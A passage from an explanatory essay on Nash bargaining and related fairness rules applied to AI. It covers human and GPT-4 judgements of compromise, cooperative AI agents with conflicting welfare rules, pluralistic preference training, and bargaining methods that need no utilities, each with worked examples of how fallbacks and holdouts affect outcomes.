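| Both | 73% | 11% | 16% | 76% |
| None | 54% | 17% | 29% | 42% |

The charts don't seem to have steered people towards the rule they illustrated, since the area chart, which should have favoured the sum, produced the most support for the Nash rule. Without charts, many participants may have been guessing, since only 42% found the answer the rules agreed on.

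To test whether people simply like equality, Moore and colleagues compared the Nash rule with a sum that subtracts a penalty for inequality, and with a rule that does the most for the worst-off group. Participants favoured the Nash rule's proposal when it differed from either. They also preferred the Nash rule to the sum in a second set of scenarios, where benefits could be anything from 1 to 101.

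This is some evidence that people object when two thirds of a population takes nearly everything, which both the sum and a majority vote would allow. But the groups were all the same size, so the study doesn't show how much people would concede to a group of 1%. The participants also judged as outsiders. No group could refuse a proposal or make threats, and no group's benefit depended on another's loss.

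Moore and colleagues gave the same scenarios to language models. They replaced the charts with written instructions for calculating the product, the sum, both or neither. When the rules disagreed, GPT-4 supported the Nash rule even more strongly than people did. When the rules agreed, GPT-4 beat chance in the main set only if it had the instructions for the product alone, though it beat chance in every condition of the second set. Its support for the Nash rule when the rules disagreed therefore doesn't show that it reasons about compromise as people do. Smaller models chose almost at random. These models are old, and current ones may behave differently.

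The choice between the two rules may not matter in most everyday cases. When Moore and colleagues applied both to three existing datasets, the rules gave different answers in 89 of 12,600 cases in one, 3 of 291 in another and 1,521 of 98,694 in the third. (The paper gives the last figure as 15%, but these counts come to 1.5%.)

### The missing fallback

A product can give absurd results when some of the numbers are negative. Moore and colleagues therefore allowed no benefit below 1, which they describe as what each group gets without an agreement. But their formula multiplies the benefits rather than the gains over 1, so in effect it treats zero as the no-agreement outcome.

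A different fallback could reverse the result. As an illustration, suppose that everyone's visits would cost $30 more if the groups failed to agree. The gains would then be 31, 131 and 131 under the unequal proposal, and 81 each under the equal one. The products would be 531,991 and 531,441, so the Nash rule would narrowly pick the unequal proposal. The two favoured groups would benefit from a threat that hurt everyone equally, whereas a threat like that gained Ada nothing when she and Ben could pay each other. The example scenario doesn't specify what happens without an agreement, so the participants' answers can't show which fallback people consider fair.

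Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, met the same difficulty in its moral parliament tool, a program that applies the parliamentary approach to moral uncertainty. Its builders found that the Nash option was very sensitive to the chosen default, so someone could get different advice from the same moral beliefs by changing that one setting. The delegates stand for moral theories, so the tool does not show how often a hostile group of people would exploit this weakness.

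### Agents that disagree about fairness

Two AIs may also follow different rules because different owners trained them. Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021), in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, studied what happens when such agents meet. In their simplest game, two agents each choose a Bach or a Stravinsky concert. If both choose Bach, the first agent gets 4 and the second gets 1. If both choose Stravinsky, each gets 2. If they choose differently, both get 0.

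Maximising the sum of the payoffs selects Bach, while the egalitarian rule selects Stravinsky. The Nash rule selects a fair coin toss between the two, which gives the agents average payoffs of 3 and 1.5. Two agents that follow different reasonable rules can therefore end up at different concerts and get nothing.

In one of the training methods, an agent learns to maximise a chosen measure of joint welfare. If its partner departs from the expected behaviour, the agent minimises the partner's reward as punishment. The other method has no explicit welfare measure. Both methods usually produced agents that cooperated with strangers in games with a single obvious cooperative outcome, such as the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. In bargaining games, separately trained agents did slightly worse if they used the same welfare measure and much worse if they used different ones. Agents without an explicit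 measure also had trouble, because separate training runs settled on different outcomes.

One of the bargaining games takes place on a grid where two coins appear at a time. The players must reach the first coin together to collect it, and it benefits one player more than the other. Only the player whose colour matches the second coin can collect it. Their combined payoff is highest if they always share the first coin, but under a rule that penalises inequality, the less favoured player can sometimes take the second. The table gives scores for pairs of separately trained agents, where 1 is the best possible result under one of the rules and 0 is a complete failure to cooperate.

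| First player accepts | Second player accepts the sum | Second player accepts the inequality penalty | Second player accepts either |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sum | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| The inequality penalty | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Either | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

The two pairs with opposite rules scored 0.12 and 0.92, probably because the game favours one player. If that player follows the sum rule and the other takes extra coins, the favoured player mistakes this for cheating and punishes it. With the rules reversed, each player asks for less than the other would allow, so neither has a reason to punish the other.

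As a remedy, Stastny and colleagues propose making an agent flexible by giving it a set of acceptable rules (last row and column). If its partner seems to be following a different rule, the agent picks again from its set instead of punishing, but it still punishes behaviour it classifies as cheating. Making the first player flexible raises the worst score from 0.12 to 0.91, and making only the second player flexible raises it to 0.69. In the concert game, agents failed to coordinate only when their sets had no rule in common.

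But a flexible agent follows whichever rule a stubborn partner insists on. In the concert game, a first agent that accepts either concert gets 2 instead of 4 if its partner will only go to Stravinsky. The stubborn agent has the power of a holdout, so its owner has a reason to train it to be stubborn.

Stastny and colleagues prove that there is a limit to how well agents can avoid this. Suppose each agent follows a plan for its own favourite concert, and neither could gain by departing from its plan if its partner followed the matching one. When these two agents play each other, neither can expect more than it would get at the other's favourite concert, which is 2 for the first agent and 1 for the second. Their combined payoff is then lower than at either concert. An agent that does better than this against many kinds of partner can be exploited.

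These experiments cover holdouts and punishments that agents carry out by mistake. They contain no spoilers, because the agents lower each other's rewards only as a tactic. The agents can't lie about their preferences, since each knows the other's rewards.

Stastny and colleagues suggest that future agents might discuss which principle to use. *Learning to Negotiate* (2026) describes a related approach, in which language models learn by deliberating over conflicts between values. A model trained by deliberating with others resolved conflicts better than the model it started from, while one trained alone did worse than that starting model. But a higher score doesn't show whether a stubborn participant got more than its share.

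### Training on many people's preferences

Zhong, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Pluralistic Alignment*, gave one of the first theories of how to train a single model on the preferences of several known parties. (An early version was titled *Provable Multi-Party Reinforcement Learning with Diverse Human Feedback*.) In their example, half the population values answers A, B and C at 1, 1/2 and 0, and the other half values them at 0, 1/2 and 1. If developers pool everyone's comparisons, the three answers look equally good, and the model may give A or C, which leaves half the population with nothing. If they record which party made each comparison, they can use the Nash rule, which picks the answer with the highest product of the two halves' values. The rule can identify B as the compromise, because its product is 1/4 and the others' products are 0.

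The method assumes that all parties care about the same few features to different degrees, so data from one party helps estimate what another wants. It then picks the policy with the largest product under the least favourable preferences that fit the data. If each party makes four times as many comparisons, the bound on what the parties lose through estimation errors halves.

The parties in this theory have no explicit fallback. The method adds a constant, C₀, to everyone's utilities to make them all positive, then multiplies the results. In effect, this sets the fallback at C₀ below the original zero. People's comparisons can't determine what C₀ should be, because it adds the same amount to both answers. But Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that different values of C₀ can lead to different policies.

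For example, suppose one answer is worth 3 to Ada and −2 to Ben before adding the constant C₀, and another is worth 0 to both. If C₀ is 4, the products are 7 × 2 = 14 and 4 × 4 = 16, so the model gives the second answer. If C₀ is 10, the products are 13 × 8 = 104 and 10 × 10 = 100, so it gives the first. As C₀ grows, the rule becomes more like maximizing the sum and protects Ben less.

A very low C₀ has the opposite risk. As an illustration, suppose nine parties would each gain 1 from an answer and a tenth would lose 1, while a second answer is worth 0 to everyone. If C₀ is 1.001, the tenth party's utility from the first answer is so close to zero that the second answer wins. If C₀ is 1.01, the first answer wins. Whoever sets C₀ can therefore give a small party something close to a veto, or take it away.

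Zhong and colleagues leave others to decide who the parties are, how much weight they get and which preferences are admissible. A hostile party would count like any other unless the designers excluded it, and a faction that got itself listed as two parties would double its weight. The theory also assumes that people give honest feedback, but Kleine Buening and colleagues showed that people can manipulate such methods.

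Nash learning from human feedback is sometimes confused with Nash bargaining, but *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) explains that it looks for a Nash equilibrium, not a Nash bargain. Two versions of a model compete to give the answer that people prefer more often, with a penalty for differing too much from an earlier model. The method has no fallback to protect anyone. Without the penalty, if 51% of people always chose one answer and 49% always chose another, the model would always give the majority's answer. The method's guarantee is that, in the worst case, total utility comes about as close to the best possible total as any rule can get when it sees only anonymous comparisons.

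Language models can also write statements on behalf of a group. *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (2025) proposes a lottery over complete statements that maximises Nash welfare, the product of people's expected utilities. If nine people want one statement, the tenth wants another, and neither side values the other's statement at all, the lottery picks the tenth person's statement with 10% probability. More generally, no group could make its members better off by taking its proportional share of the probability and assigning it to statements of its own choice.

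This protects a minority from being ignored. Since the rule multiplies the utilities themselves, its fallback is in effect a utility of zero. The rule also requires utilities that are never negative, so it can't represent someone finding a statement far worse than no statement at all. In Yudkowsky's objection to the random-dictator fallback, such harms gave the spoilers their power.

Something like a Nash bargain can even arise without anyone planning it. If users select a model's best outputs and developers retrain the model on them, the users' preferences gradually shape what it produces. *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse* (2026) proves that when different users' favourite outputs are far enough apart, the result approaches the maximum of a weighted Nash product. With two groups, a group with 10% of the weight gets about 10% of the outputs. Simulations matched this prediction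 more closely as the distance between the favourites grew. Neither group wants to spoil the other's outputs. But if the weights depended on how many outputs each group selected, a small group could gain influence just by selecting more.

### Bargains between training objectives

In several papers that apply the Nash rule to training, the bargainers are tasks that a single model has to learn, or parts of the model, rather than people. According to *Expert Merging in Sparse Mixture of Experts with Nash Bargaining* (2025), researchers commonly treat each small change to a model as a bargain between tasks, with no change as the fallback. The paper applies the same idea to merging "experts", parts of a network that specialise in different inputs.

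*Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026) includes a version for language models with several training goals. At each step, every goal gets a weight of about 1 divided by its expected improvement from that step, the same relation between weights and gains as in Ada and Ben's bargain. A goal that conflicts with the others therefore gets more weight when it improves little. The method caps the weights to keep the calculation stable, which would presumably also limit how far one conflicting goal could hold back the rest.

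The fallback at each step is the current model, so training consists of thousands of separate bargains. Separate Nash bargains can waste a lot in total, as in Ada and Ben's two decisions, so fixed weights might do better here too.

*Nash-Bargaining HalpernSGD via Limited-Memory MultiLRSGA* (2026) instead has the objectives compete until they reach an equilibrium, and uses their results there as the fallback. Training then maximises the product of the improvements over that fallback. If designers did this with people, threats that nobody would want to carry out would not affect the fallback, as in Diffractor's first alternative to the CoCo value. But the method would reward whoever did best in open competition, and a spoiler's harm would count in full because he would choose to cause it.

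### Bargaining without utilities

All these methods need numbers for how much people value each outcome, but people can much more easily say which of two outcomes they prefer. *Cooperative Bargaining Games Without Utilities* (Gupta, Karabag and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that needs only each party's ideal outcome and the direction that party would most like to move from the current proposal.

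The mediator starts with any proposal. Each party pulls it in its preferred direction, and pulls harder the further the proposal is from its ideal. The mediator adds up the pulls, moves the proposal a little way in the resulting direction, and repeats this until the pulls balance. Suppose Ada wants a number to be 0 and Ben wants it to be 1. The proposal moves to 1/2, because whoever is further from their ideal pulls harder. If both always pulled equally hard, it would stay wherever it started.

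Now suppose Ada's dissatisfaction grows with the fourth power of the distance from her ideal, while Ben's grows with the square. If the fallback leaves each with a dissatisfaction of 1, the Nash rule gives about 0.60 and the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule about 0.62, both farther from Ada's ideal than before. The new method still gives 1/2, because neither party's preferred direction has changed. Gupta and colleagues use a similar example to prove that no method that uses only preferred directions can always find the Nash or Kalai-Smorodinsky solution.

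The change in Ada's dissatisfaction affects which gambles she would accept. Gupta and colleagues' method ignores this information, so people no longer gain an advantage from being willing to take risks. The method also satisfies symmetry, and it satisfies contraction independence if the pulls can balance at only one point. Under further assumptions about people's preferences, Gupta and colleagues prove that the method always converges and that its result is Pareto optimal.

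The researchers tested the new method on simulated agents. In one experiment, ten agents on a two-dimensional plane wanted to be near the centre and near members of their own group, but far from the other group. When the researchers distorted one group's utilities without changing which outcomes it preferred, the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky rules shifted heavily in that group's favour, while the new method's result remained balanced.

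In the other experiment, ten simulated investors with different time horizons and attitudes to risk chose a shared portfolio of 5 to 50 stocks. The mediator estimated their preferred directions by asking whether they liked a new portfolio better than the current one. More questions gave more accurate results, and larger portfolios needed more questions. Even with far fewer questions than stocks, the median result was closer to the exact solution than the starting portfolio was.

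Gupta and colleagues say that the method is robust to exaggeration. This is true of how strongly people claim to feel, but not of what they claim to want. When the parties bargain over a single number, the pulls balance at the average of their ideals. Suppose the number can be anything from 0 to 100, nine people want 10 and a tenth wants 20. If he is honest, the result is 11. If he says he wants 100, it is 19, almost exactly what he wanted. (This example is an illustration.)

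Like the weighted sum, the method ignores the fallback. Threats to worsen the fallback therefore have no effect, but a party can end up worse off than with no agreement. None of the simulated agents wanted to harm the others, but the arithmetic extends easily to one who does. If 99 people want the number to be 0 and a spoiler wants it to be 100 because that would hurt them, the result is 1. He can't demand more by wanting a worse harm, but the method moves the number from 0 to 1 even if that would be a disaster for the other 99.
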